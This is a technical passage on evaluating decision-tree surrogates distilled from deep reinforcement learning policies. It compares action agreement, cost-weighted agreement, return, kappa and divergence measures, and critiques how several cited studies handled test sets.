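The equation also holds over the teacher's episodes instead of the surrogate's, but then the values have to be the surrogate's. At each of the teacher's states, one needs the return the surrogate would earn after the teacher's action and after its own action, with the surrogate in control from the next step on. A recording of the teacher and the teacher's value function are therefore not enough to compute the return lost, because they combine the teacher's states with the teacher's gaps, and neither version of the equation uses that combination.

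### A corridor with two exits

Bastani and colleagues built a small example in which choosing a policy by counting disagreements gives the wrong one. It has a size parameter $k$, a horizon of $T = 3(k+1)$ and a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the horizon is $T = 30$.

The agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 19 cells, numbered from −9 to 9, and can go left, right or down. Cell 9, at the right end, gives a reward of $T - \alpha = 29.5$, and cell −9, at the left end, gives no reward. In cell −8, "down" leads to a side room that gives a reward of 30. The episode ends one step after the agent reaches either end or the side room, and it ends at once if the agent tries an action that isn't available in its current cell.

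The teacher is the best policy, which goes left eight times and then down, for a return of 30. Each of the two surrogates can take only one action. Always-left matches the teacher as far as cell −8, then continues left into the dead end and gets a return of 0. Always-right goes the opposite way from the start and gets a return of 29.5.

| | Always-left | Always-right |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in which it disagrees with the teacher | −8 | 0 to 8 |
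| Disagreements per episode | 1 | 9 |
| Disagreement rate over 30 steps | 3.3% | 30% |
| Return (teacher: 30) | 0 | 29.5 |
| Sum of action gaps | 30 | 0.5 |

The rates count the steps after an episode has ended as agreement. Over the ten steps that each surrogate plays, always-right agrees with the teacher 10% of the time and always-left 90%. Either way, the surrogate with the higher agreement earns nothing. Testing on the teacher's states also favors always-left, because the teacher passes through nine cells before the side room, and always-left is wrong in one of them while always-right is wrong in all nine.

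The action gaps show why the rate misleads. When always-right steps from cell 0 to cell 1, the gap is zero because a teacher that took over there could still walk back and reach the side room well before step 30. The gap stays zero in every cell through cell 7. The only irreversible step always-right takes is from cell 8 into the right-hand exit, and it costs 0.5, the difference between the two prizes. Always-left makes a single mistake that costs 30, so its mean cost per disagreement is 540 times that of always-right.

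The contrast grows as the corridor gets longer. The disagreement rate of always-left is $1/T$, which goes to zero while its return stays at zero. Always-right disagrees in $k$ out of $3(k+1)$ steps, a rate that approaches one third, while its loss stays at $\alpha$. (Bastani and colleagues' appendix gives this rate as $1 - 1/T$, which is inconsistent with their remark that both policies finish in $k+1$ steps, but the conclusion still holds.) The linear bound, with $u = 30$ here, gives a loss of 30 for always-left, which is exact, and 270 for always-right, although the maximum possible loss in this game is 30.

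### Weighting a state by its worst action

To train a tree with the costs in mind, one would like to charge it the gap of the action it takes. But this depends on which wrong action the tree will choose, and no one knows that before the tree exists. VIPER therefore gives each state a weight that doesn't depend on the tree, the teacher's value minus the value of the worst action:

$$w_t(s) = V_t(s) - \min_a Q_t(s,a).$$

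In each round, VIPER samples a new training set from all the state-action pairs collected so far, drawing each pair with probability proportional to the weight of its state. A state with weight 20 is 200 times as likely to be drawn as one with weight 0.1. CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm, then fits a tree to the new set, counting all examples equally. A tree's expected error on the resampled data is proportional to its weighted error on the original data, so CART needs no modification.

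No action can cost more than the worst one, so the weight fits between the exact identity and the linear bound:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{\hat\pi}}\big[w_t(s)\,D_t\big] \;\le\; uT\tilde e.$$

If there are only two actions and the teacher takes the better one, the only possible mistake is to take the worst action, so the first inequality holds with equality. This applies to cart-pole, provided the values are right.

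The same weights give a cost-weighted version of agreement. Over a set of test states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with $D_i = 1$ where the policies disagree,

$$A_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w(s_i)\,D_i}{\sum_i w(s_i)}.$$

Suppose that 95 of 100 test states have weight 0.1 and the other five have weight 20, for a total of 109.5. A tree that errs in ten of the low-weight states has an agreement of 90% and a weighted agreement of 99.1%. If it errs in two of the high-weight states, its agreement is 98% and its weighted agreement is 63.5%. Plain agreement doesn't capture this difference, but it is still used. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses unweighted agreement with the network on 20,000 held-out pairs to score trees that have about 1,800 internal nodes each.

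The numerator, averaged per episode over the surrogate's own rollouts, is a bound on the return lost, in units of reward. Dividing by the total weight gives a percentage, which isn't such a bound and can overrate a bad surrogate. A surrogate that lets the pole lean further than it should passes through more critical states, which raises the denominator, so each mistake lowers the score less. It's better to report the numerator as well.

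### The worst action is often not the one taken

The worst-action weight also ranks the two corridor policies incorrectly. In cell 0 the teacher can expect a return of 30. The worst action is "down", which isn't available there and so ends the episode with nothing, giving a weight of 30. The weight is also 30 in every other cell where either surrogate disagrees with the teacher. Always-left makes one mistake and always-right makes nine, so the weighted total is lower for always-left, at 30 against 270, just as the plain count is. Bastani and colleagues' theorem about this example concerns the exact gap, which ranks the two policies correctly, and not the weight VIPER uses for resampling.

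The failure depends on how the example treats unavailable actions. If they only wasted a step, the weight would be 30 in cell −8, 0.5 in cell 8 and zero in every other cell that either surrogate visits, and always-right would win easily. The weight therefore measures how dangerous a state is for a policy that might take any action. Many environments have a disastrous action in nearly every state (a car can always swerve off the road), so their weights are nearly uniform and cost-weighted agreement is close to ordinary agreement.

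This problem is easy to avoid when measuring a finished tree. The worst action is used during training because the tree's choice isn't known yet, but afterward one can look up the tree's action in each state and use the gap of that action. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, do something similar while they build a surrogate from many small linear policies. They feed the surrogate's action to the teacher's critic, the network that estimates action values, and add new pieces where the value is lowest. This also works for continuous actions, where finding the worst action would require a search. However, they rank states by $Q$ alone and don't subtract $V$, so a state that is already bad, where no action would help, ranks high on their list even if the surrogate does exactly what the teacher would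 do.

*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a decision tree to a teacher policy, found by dynamic programming, that decides which requests to a language-model service get a lower-quality answer when the load is high. The tree's objective is the exact gap in value between its action and the best action in each state, weighted by how often the state occurs under the teacher. This isn't the return the tree loses, because the state frequencies are the teacher's, and the study also runs the tree in simulation to estimate its cost.

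How often the surrogate visits a state matters as much as the action-value gap there. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, gave VIPER exact action values, which they could compute because their problems were small, and limited its trees to a depth of three. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.67 on a 4-by-4 grid with holes to avoid, while the best tree of that depth that they found scored 0.96. On a 12-by-12 grid, the scores were 0.19 and 0.68. They traced the failure on the larger grid to leaves that VIPER had used on the right-hand side, where the teacher often goes but the small tree never does. Gaps in states the surrogate doesn't visit contribute nothing to the identity, so fitting them wastes some of the tree's eight leaves.

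Researchers disagree on whether the weighting improves training. Bastani and colleagues credit it for VIPER's much smaller Pong trees, but *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) reports that VIPER's returns hardly differ from those of unweighted trees of equal depth.

### Where the action values come from

Vos and Verwer could calculate $V$ and $Q$, but for a neural teacher we have only estimates. These can be poor even when the teacher plays well, because playing well only requires the right action to have the highest estimated value.

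Noise in the network's estimates can inflate a weight based on the difference between the best and worst action values. If three actions in a state are all truly worth 10 and the network estimates them at 9, 10 and 11, the true weight is 0 but the estimated weight is 2. When all actions are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected estimated weight is 1.13 times the errors' standard deviation with two actions and 3.64 times with 18, the most that an Atari game offers. The weight is therefore biased upward in states where the choice of action doesn't matter, and the bias grows with the number of actions.

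The same effect causes a known fault in training. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that when several actions have the same true value, the maximum of their estimates is too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) compared the values estimated by the deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of teacher that VIPER copied for Atari Pong, with the rewards its policy collected. The estimates were consistently too high, and in some games vastly so. Overestimation distorts the gaps between actions only when it is uneven, because an error that raises all actions in a state equally leaves the gaps unchanged. If the teacher always takes its top-rated action, no other action can have a higher estimate, so an estimated gap is never negative, and a surrogate is penalized even when it chooses a better action than the teacher.

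The estimates are also usually of discounted return, because most training methods count a reward $n$ steps away at $\gamma^n$ times its size. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cart-pole fall at the very start loses 200 steps of return but only about 87 in discounted value. VIPER further assumes that the values don't vary with time, so a push that drops the pole has the same weight at step 5 as at step 195, though the first loses nearly the whole episode and the second about five steps.

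Policy-gradient methods train the action probabilities directly, so their teachers may have no action values. For these teachers, Bastani and colleagues set $Q(s,a) = \log \pi^*(s,a)$, the logarithm of the probability that the teacher takes $a$. They base this on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random as well as for its return. With reward in suitable units, the optimal policy there picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$, so differences between log-probabilities equal differences between action values. A teacher trained in the ordinary way needn't satisfy this, because its training keeps raising the probability of the better action even when the advantage is tiny. Its log-probabilities measure its confidence, which can be high even when the choice barely affects the return. If it pushes left with probability 0.999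 and right with 0.001, the state's weight is $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$, whether pushing right would lower the return by a hundredth of a point or lose the whole episode.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, checked both kinds of weight against simulation, using agents trained on two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. For agents with action values, the weight was the difference between the highest and lowest value. For policy-gradient agents, it was the difference between the highest and lowest log-probability. To measure the actual loss, they replaced the agent's actions with random ones for a set number of steps, let the agent carry on, and averaged the drop in discounted reward over repeated runs.

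They describe the relationship as noisy and weak. In Beamrider, up to four random actions had a measured effect on return of about zero at many of the moments with the highest weights. In Pong, a policy-gradient agent that scored between 20 and 21 out of a possible 21 seemed to underrate the importance of a whole range of moments with middling weights, so near-perfect play did not guarantee reliable weights. Some noise is expected, because a random action is usually not the worst one. Grushin and colleagues also used the weights to estimate how many random actions the agent could survive at each moment. For the policy-gradient agent in Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of its losses. The weights can therefore direct a person's attention to the right part of an episode, but they aren't accurate enough to turn a weighted agreement score into a figure for lost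 return.

Overrating a harmless state and underrating a critical one both distort the score, but underrating a critical state does more harm. Overrating adds a spurious penalty that a reader can discover by investigating it, whereas underrating leaves a fatal disagreement almost unpenalized.

If the simulator can save and reload its state, the effect of each disagreement on return can be measured without the network's estimates. For each disagreement in the surrogate's rollouts, the simulator reloads the state, the surrogate's action is forced, and the teacher finishes the episode. The result is compared with an episode in which the teacher has control from that state on, and averaging over repetitions reduces the effect of chance. Discounted values don't need the whole episode. Grushin and colleagues show that, if rewards are spread evenly over time, the steps after the first $h$ contribute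 a share $\gamma^h$ of the total, so 459 steps are enough for an error of 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. This method is more work than running the two policies and subtracting their returns, and by the identity it must give the same total, but it also shows whether the surrogate loses its return in a few states or in many.

### Disagreements that cost no reward

Even with exact action gaps, a cost-weighted score measures only how well the surrogate would replace the network. The always-right surrogate earns 98% of the teacher's return, and eight of its nine disagreements lose none of it, so it is a good replacement if only return matters. But someone who reads it as an explanation of the network will conclude that the network heads for the right-hand exit, when it goes left every time.

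When a tree will replace the network, there is a good case for ignoring disagreements that don't lower return. Viano and colleagues point out that a learner trained to copy the teacher's actions must also copy its choices between equally good actions, which may be arbitrary. Their algorithm tries to match only the teacher's return, querying the teacher in states the learner visits. With student networks narrower than the teacher's, it achieved higher return than both behavior cloning and DAgger, and its advantage was largest when the student was much less expressive than the teacher. Those students were networks, but a 31-node tree also has limited capacity, and even less of it for reproducing arbitrary choices.

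The network's arbitrary choices are part of its behavior, and a user who wants an explanation may be asking about them. The action gap also leaves out anything the reward doesn't measure, such as the pole's wobble. Unweighted agreement on the states the network visits counts disagreements even when they don't affect the reward, but it doesn't separate arbitrary choices from real preferences.

Work on comparing two agents distinguishes their disagreements by what happens afterwards. *I Don't Think So* (2021) finds states in which two agents choose different actions, lets each agent continue from there for a fixed number of steps, and ranks the disagreements by how much the values of the two final states differ. It adds up both agents' valuations because their action values may be on different scales. A tree has no valuation to add, and in the corridor this ranking would put most of always-right's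 choices near the bottom. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) also runs both policies from each disagreement, but it records the states they reach as data about what each policy prefers. Five steps from the start of the corridor, the teacher is in cell −5 and always-right is in cell 5, although the action gap at the start is zero.

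## Experiments that compare actions on a fixed set of states

A fixed-state test compares the teacher's action with the surrogate's action in each state on a stored list and reports the percentage of states in which they match. The surrogate never acts in the environment, so the test can use previously recorded states and needs no simulator. The percentage depends on how the tester picked the states, whether the surrogate trained on the same states or near-copies of them, and how much the teacher's actions vary.

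### Choosing the states

If the state consists of a few numbers, the simplest fixed set is a uniform grid, like the earlier one for cart-pole. Each added variable multiplies the number of points, so a grid over images is infeasible.

Agreement measured on states recorded from the teacher's episodes is teacher-state agreement, the quantity in the earlier bounds. Many of those states may be routine, so researchers sometimes change the mix. For one task, Dahlin and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes of a teacher that chose among three actions, then balanced the training data by keeping equal numbers of states for each action, 167,085 in all. Based on the teacher's average episode length, the full recording would have had about 231,000 states, so balancing removed over a quarter of them. A test set balanced in the same way would give a different agreement percentage from the full recording, because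 each action would count equally, however rare it is in the teacher's episodes.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) added random noise to the teacher's actions during recording. The noise pushed a pendulum towards falling, so the recording included the teacher's recoveries, which an undisturbed episode would lack. A test on these recorded states includes some that a poor surrogate might reach.

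### Agreement beside return in three tasks

An early study by Dahlin and colleagues reported both action agreement and return for trees of different sizes. One of their tasks was MountainCar, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the actions are to push left, push right or do nothing. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The teacher, a network with 1,419 parameters, reached the top in all 100 test episodes, with an average return of −154.05.

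They fitted hard trees of depth 2 to 9, and also soft trees, in which each node weighs all the inputs together and outputs a probability of branching right. They then compared the trees' actions with the teacher's on a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities. For the hard trees, agreement rose with every added level, and trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly exceeded the teacher's return. Among the soft trees, the one of depth 5 had the highest agreement and the best return, and the confidence interval for its return overlapped with the teacher's.

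They compared agreement with another measure of fidelity, the root mean square difference between the returns that the teacher and the surrogate earned when started from each of 400 grid points. This error hardly changed with depth, and for the hard trees it rose slightly, even though the deepest hard trees were the ones that matched the teacher's return. They concluded that agreement predicted return better. One likely reason is that the error penalizes a surrogate equally for doing better or worse than the teacher from a given starting point.

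In CartPole, grid agreement was less informative about return. It was essentially the same for hard trees of every depth, and all but the depth-3 tree earned the full 200. Among soft trees, the depth-9 tree had the highest agreement, but it is not among those the paper lists as reaching 200, which have depths 2 to 5 and 7. The paper's discussion doesn't fit that list, because it names depth 6 as the only soft tree with high agreement and low return.

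A rough count supports their explanation that good policies seldom reach many of the grid states. If a good teacher keeps the cart within one unit of the centre and the pole within five degrees of upright, only four of the ten grid positions and four of the ten grid angles lie in that range, so the teacher doesn't visit 84% of the grid. The grid may have worked better on MountainCar because that task has only two variables, and the car passes through many combinations of them as it rocks back and forth.

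The last task was CarRacing, in which a car seen from above has to complete a lap. The state is an image of 96 by 96 pixels and there are 12 actions. A grid over these states was not possible, so they recorded the teacher's laps, put a random 90% of the frames into a training set, and measured agreement on the other 10%. On each of three separate tracks, trees of depth 16 or more had near-perfect agreement and matched the teacher's return. On a set that combined all three tracks, a tree needed a depth of 20 to match the return, and its agreement was above 99%. They also tried kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing a new frame with stored training frames. Most of these had perfect agreement and drove as well as the teacher, but those with roughly 60% agreement or less were unusable as drivers.

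### Repeated laps in the training and test sets

The near-perfect scores in CarRacing probably come from how the frames were split. In this setup, every lap on a track starts from the same point at zero speed. If the simulator adds no randomness and the teacher always takes its top-rated action, it drives the same lap each time.

The sample sizes fit this, since they suggest that within each set, laps of the same track had equal length. Ten laps gave 2,310 frames on the oval track, 2,500 on the square one and 3,320 on the zigzag one, all multiples of ten. Rounding could explain that, but the combined set, with four laps of each track, had 4,068 frames, which is 4 × 1,017. If the laps had varied in length, the totals would have been divisible by the number of laps only by luck.

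The kernel machines give stronger evidence. On the combined set, those that stored the fewest frames kept 28% of the training frames. The training set was 90% of the 4,068 frames, or 3,661, so they kept about 1,025. If the laps were identical, the recording contained 1,017 different frames. Those machines seem to have kept about one copy of each.

With four copies of every frame, a random split leaves about one test frame in a thousand without a copy in the training set, and with ten copies this almost never happens. The test therefore measured how well the trees had memorized their training frames. The match in return is also unsurprising, because a tree that gives the teacher's action on every frame of a lap will drive the same lap from the same start. The results show that the trees can replay the recorded laps, but not what they would do from another starting point.

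### Splitting by step or by episode

Even when no two episodes are identical, consecutive states are usually very similar. Splitting the data by step puts some of these similar states in the training set and others in the test set, so holding out whole episodes is safer.

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) tested decision trees on both held-out parts of a recording and new episodes. Their teachers were networks trained on 13 Atari games. They converted each screen into a list of moving shapes with positions and velocities, and fitted a decision tree to the teacher's choices over 25 episodes, which began with 0 to 24 idle steps. They first split this recording into five parts and tested on each part in turn, but they don't specify whether they split by step or by episode. They then tested on five new episodes that began with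 25 to 29 idle steps. They also repeated the experiment with "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action with a probability of 25%, which makes episodes more varied.

| Game | Five-part split | New episodes | Five-part split, sticky | New episodes, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 74.1% | 58.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| Demon Attack | 87.7% | 67.8% | 79.6% | 64.6% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 99.5% | 78.0% | 65.3% |
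| Seaquest | 93.2% | 99.0% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 98.2% | 85.6% | 96.3% |

The drops in Boxing and Demon Attack are what one would expect if the tree had partly memorized its episodes. The rises are harder to explain, because training the final tree on 25 episodes instead of the equivalent of 20 can hardly account for a gain of 20 points in Space Invaders. Without sticky actions the games have little randomness, so a new episode that starts one idle step later may largely repeat an old one. Holding out whole episodes does not test generalization if they repeat the training episodes. The Space Invaders score on new episodes fell from 99.5% to 65.3% once sticky actions made the episodes differ.

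The two tests without sticky actions may not have used the same kind of model, either. Sieusahai and Guzdial also report cross-entropy, which is the average log-loss over the test states. A fully grown tree gives every action a probability of 0 or 1. Software usually replaces the 0 with a tiny number such as $10^{-15}$, so each mistake has a log-loss of $-\ln 10^{-15} \approx 34.5$. The cross-entropy is then 34.5 times the error rate and adds no information beyond the agreement rate. For Demon Attack in the five-part split, 12.3% errors give 4.25, which matches the reported value. But for Pong on new episodes they report 90.0% agreement and a cross-entropy of 0.33, whereas a fully grown tree would have had about 3.5. The Pong scores may come from the ensemble of 100 trees that they used elsewhere in the study, which they found to perform about as well as a single tree.

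The ensemble was used to check whether the surrogate and teacher rely on the same features, which a match rate can't test. The shapes that mattered most to the surrogate's choice were given values from other states, chosen to change the surrogate's prediction as much as possible. The teacher's action in the altered state changed in 72% of cases on average, from 40.6% in Asterix to 94.6% in Ms. Pac-Man. Interpreting the 72% also requires knowing how often the teacher changes its action when shapes that the surrogate ignores are altered.

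### Fidelity in SILVER and ReShap

Recent papers report the same kind of percentage under the name of fidelity. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, copied teachers for two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with nine actions and Road Runner with 18. They trained the teachers with DQN and with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C. A network condensed each screen into 16 numbers, and the surrogate, which was a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression, worked from those. They define fidelity as

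$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)\},$$

where the indicator is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. The value of $F$ depends on $S$, which they don't define. Their chart of the results gives averages over 100 episodes without specifying which policy played them. If the teacher did, $F$ is teacher-state agreement, and if the surrogate did, it is surrogate-state agreement.

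The surrogates were fitted to very few examples. The method calculates how much each feature contributed to each of the teacher's decisions, sorts the decisions into one cluster per action, and finds one boundary point between each pair of clusters, which gives 36 points for nine actions and 153 for 18. It converts these points back into states, labels them with the teacher's actions, and fits the surrogate to them. With so few examples, modest fidelity is unsurprising. Fidelity also didn't track return. The logistic regression for the PPO teacher in Ms. Pac-Man had a fidelity of 82.9% and a low return, while the tree for the DQN teacher in Road Runner had a fidelity of 54.7% and a return slightly above the teacher's.

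Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, kept the formula but replaced the boundary points with every state the teacher visited in 1,000 episodes. They added LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land softly. Their results for return are percentages of the teacher's return:

| Game and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
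| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression does badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds the result. A prediction halfway between actions 6 and 8 becomes action 7, which may be unrelated to both.

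For the DQN teacher in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, but the tree earned less than a quarter of the logistic regression's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That suits a surrogate meant to replace the network, but a surrogate that doubles a weak teacher's return is not a good explanation of that teacher. The percentages of the teacher's return are also hard to interpret because returns in LunarLander can be negative. If the teacher averaged 20 points, 198.4% would be a gain of about 20 points and −1,471% a loss of about 314. Return differences in points would show whether the gains and losses were large.

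It isn't clear which states the 78.0% fidelity was measured on. The surrogates trained on all the recorded pairs, and the described method includes only one recording, which suggests a score on the training data. But the scored trees were unpruned. If they grew until every leaf held a single action, they would match the teacher on practically all their training states, because two LunarLander states are rarely identical. The 78.0% would then have to come from other states, perhaps from the surrogate's own episodes. If the trees had a size limit, it could still be a training score.

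The two papers are almost certainly stages of one project. They share their first and last authors, the Atari games, the 16 features, the formula and much of the wording, although *ReShap* doesn't cite the earlier paper. Both also include a study in which people work out a Ms. Pac-Man tree's action by hand. The questions in *ReShap* list values as high as 24,553 for features 2, 4 and 12. Those features and that scale belong to the tree in the 2025 paper, which has a threshold of 14,173 for feature 12. The worked example from the new tree uses other features, with thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence that fidelity and return diverge. Their fidelity scores also aren't comparable, because the surrogates had different training data.

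### What a constant policy would score

The A2C teachers for the two Atari games are missing from the table because each took the same action throughout its 1,000 episodes. The Ms. Pac-Man recording has 173,506 states, all with action 8, so the extracted tree is a single leaf. The tree has perfect agreement and perfect return, but Qian and colleagues rightly treat the result as uninformative.

If a teacher takes its most common action in 90% of states, a surrogate that always takes that action matches it 90% of the time. That share is the baseline for any match rate, and it is stricter than random guessing, which Sieusahai and Guzdial use when they defend the Boxing tree as better than chance. The 60% agreement of the unusable kernel machines in CarRacing is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common of the 12 actions occurred.

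A confusion table counts the states for each combination of teacher action and surrogate action. Unlike a single agreement percentage, it shows which actions the two disagree on. In this invented example, the teacher visits 1,000 states and stays where it is in most of them. Surrogates A and B each agree with it in 920 states.

| Teacher's action | States | A stays | A goes left | A goes right | B stays | B goes left | B goes right |
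|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 900 | 880 | 12 | 8 | 830 | 40 | 30 |
| Left | 60 | 36 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 55 | 1 |
| Right | 40 | 24 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 35 |

When the teacher moves, A copies the move only 40% of the time, while B copies 92% of the moves to the left and 88% of those to the right. But B also moves in 70 states where the teacher stays. Each column shows how often the teacher takes the action that the surrogate chose, which matters to someone using the surrogate as an explanation. B goes left in 97 states, and the teacher goes left in only 55 of them.

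Cohen's kappa corrects the match rate for the agreement one would expect by chance. Let $p_o$ be the observed match rate and $p_e$ the rate at which the two policies would match if each kept its own action frequencies but chose without regard to the state:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_a P(\pi^* = a)\,P(\hat\pi = a).$$

For A, $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.94 + 0.06 \times 0.036 + 0.04 \times 0.024 \approx 0.849$, so $\kappa = 0.071/0.151 \approx 0.47$.

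| | Always stays | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Average of the per-action rates | 33% | 59% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

If a teacher always takes the same action and the surrogate copies it, kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero), which is reasonable because the test can reveal little in that case. Kappa still treats all disagreements alike. If moving needlessly were disastrous and failing to move were harmless, A would be the better replacement despite its lower score, and only the action gaps could show that.

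### Teachers that choose at random

PPO and A2C networks output a probability for each action and sample from those probabilities during training. Qian and colleagues recorded their teachers in deterministic mode, in which the network always takes its most probable action. The constant A2C teachers may therefore have spread their probability over several actions. For example, a network that gives one action a probability of 12% and each of eight others 11% always takes the first action in deterministic mode.

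If the teacher samples its actions at random when in use, a perfect copy can have a lower match rate than a less faithful surrogate. Suppose the teacher takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A perfect copy that samples independently matches the teacher with probability $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$, while a surrogate that always takes the first action matches with probability 0.6.

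Comparing only the two policies' most probable actions avoids noise from sampling but discards most of the information in their probabilities. For example, a teacher that gives two actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 agrees fully with a surrogate that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, but disagrees with one that gives them 0.49 and 0.51, which is nearly identical to the teacher. Top-$k$ agreement is more lenient and counts a match if the surrogate's action is among the teacher's $k$ most probable. Like the plain match rate, it needs a baseline, since random guessing among nine actions scores 22% when $k = 2$.

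Other measures compare the full probabilities. With $p$ for the teacher's and $q$ for the surrogate's, the Kullback-Leibler divergence in a state is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero only if the two are identical. For the teacher above, a surrogate with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.023, and one with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 has 0.090. A hard tree's divergence is infinite here, for the same reason as its log-loss. Total variation distance avoids the infinity:

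$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \frac12 \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

The total variation distance between two policies in a state is the smallest probability of a mismatch that can be achieved by having both use the same random draws. If the teacher takes the first action with probability 0.6, a hard tree that always takes that action has a distance of 0.4 from the teacher, and no hard tree can do better in that state. For two deterministic policies, the distance is 0 or 1 in each state, so its average over states is the ordinary disagreement rate. The distance is therefore the natural extension of agreement to random policies.

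### Continuous actions

For actions such as forces, where exact matches practically never occur, the usual measures are the mean squared error between the two actions and the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the teacher's action in state $i$, $\hat a_i$ the surrogate's, and $\bar a$ the teacher's average. A surrogate that always outputs $\bar a$ gets an $R^2$ of 0, so this measure has the constant-policy baseline built in. Correlation is more forgiving. A surrogate that always applies exactly half the teacher's force has a correlation of 1 with it, but if the teacher's forces average zero, its $R^2$ is 0.75.

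$R^2$ also depends on the choice of states. With a mean squared error of 0.05, $R^2$ is 0.80 if the teacher's actions have a variance of 0.25, and 0.95 if the variance is 1. A recording with added noise contains more strong corrections, so it can raise $R^2$ even if the surrogate is no better.

Al-Tamari and Kadour used both measures for a regression tree of depth 7 that copied a network balancing a pendulum with forces between −3 and 3. The tree kept the pendulum up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. But it switched the direction of the force rapidly, which causes wear on real hardware, while the network acted smoothly. Squared error doesn't measure this because it ignores the order of the errors. A surrogate that always pushes 0.5 too far to the right drifts, while one that alternates between 0.5 too far right and 0.5 too far left shakes the machine, yet both have the same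 squared error.

### Surrogates that copy action values

Some surrogates predict the teacher's value estimates for the actions instead of the action it chooses. In *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues built trees that predict the action advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ in three games. They scored each tree on a held-out 10% of 50,000 examples by variance reduction, which is how much less the advantages vary within the tree's leaves than over the whole set. In Flappy Bird, their tree scored 0.0853 with 62 leaves, while a standard tree needed 1,007 leaves to score 0.0851. The best score, 0.0959, came from a tree with 1,144 leaves.

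They also divide variance reduction by the number of leaves, and their tree's ratio is 16 times as high as the standard tree's. This ratio favors small trees almost automatically, because later splits usually remove less variance than earlier ones.

Neither score measures whether the tree would choose the teacher's actions. If two actions are worth 10.0 and 10.1, a tree that predicts 10.1 and 10.0 is off by only 0.1 on each but picks the wrong action, while a tree that predicts 5 and 9 has much larger errors but picks the right one. Most of the variance can also come from differences between states, so a tree may score well by predicting which states are good or bad without distinguishing between the actions in each state.

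To measure agreement, a tester would have to enter every action for each state, take the one with the highest predicted advantage, and compare it with the teacher's. Actions that end up in the same leaf get the same prediction, so the tester also needs a rule for ties. The trees of Liu and colleagues also take as input the reward that followed the action, which is known only after the action has been taken. Such a tree can help a person understand a past step, but it can't choose the next one without a separate prediction of the reward.

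## Experiments that run the surrogate in the environment

When the surrogate controls the environment, the same rollouts give both its return and its surrogate-state agreement. Measuring the agreement requires only one extra call to the teacher's network per step.

### Counting disagreements while the surrogate acts

The following loop measures both. It assumes a simulator that can save and restore its state.

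```
steps = 0, disagreements = 0
for each test episode:
    s = starting state
    first = none
    for t = 0, 1, 2, ... until the episode ends:
        a = surrogate(s)
        b = teacher(s)
        steps = steps + 1
        if a differs from b:
            disagreements = disagreements + 1
            if first is none: first = t
        if t is a takeover step:
            save the simulator
            let the teacher play to the end; store the return it earns
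            restore the simulator
        s = next state after action a
    store the episode's return, its length and first
```

Surrogate-state agreement is the fraction of steps on which the surrogate and the teacher agree. Only the surrogate's action `a` advances the environment, and the teacher's action `b` is used for comparison.

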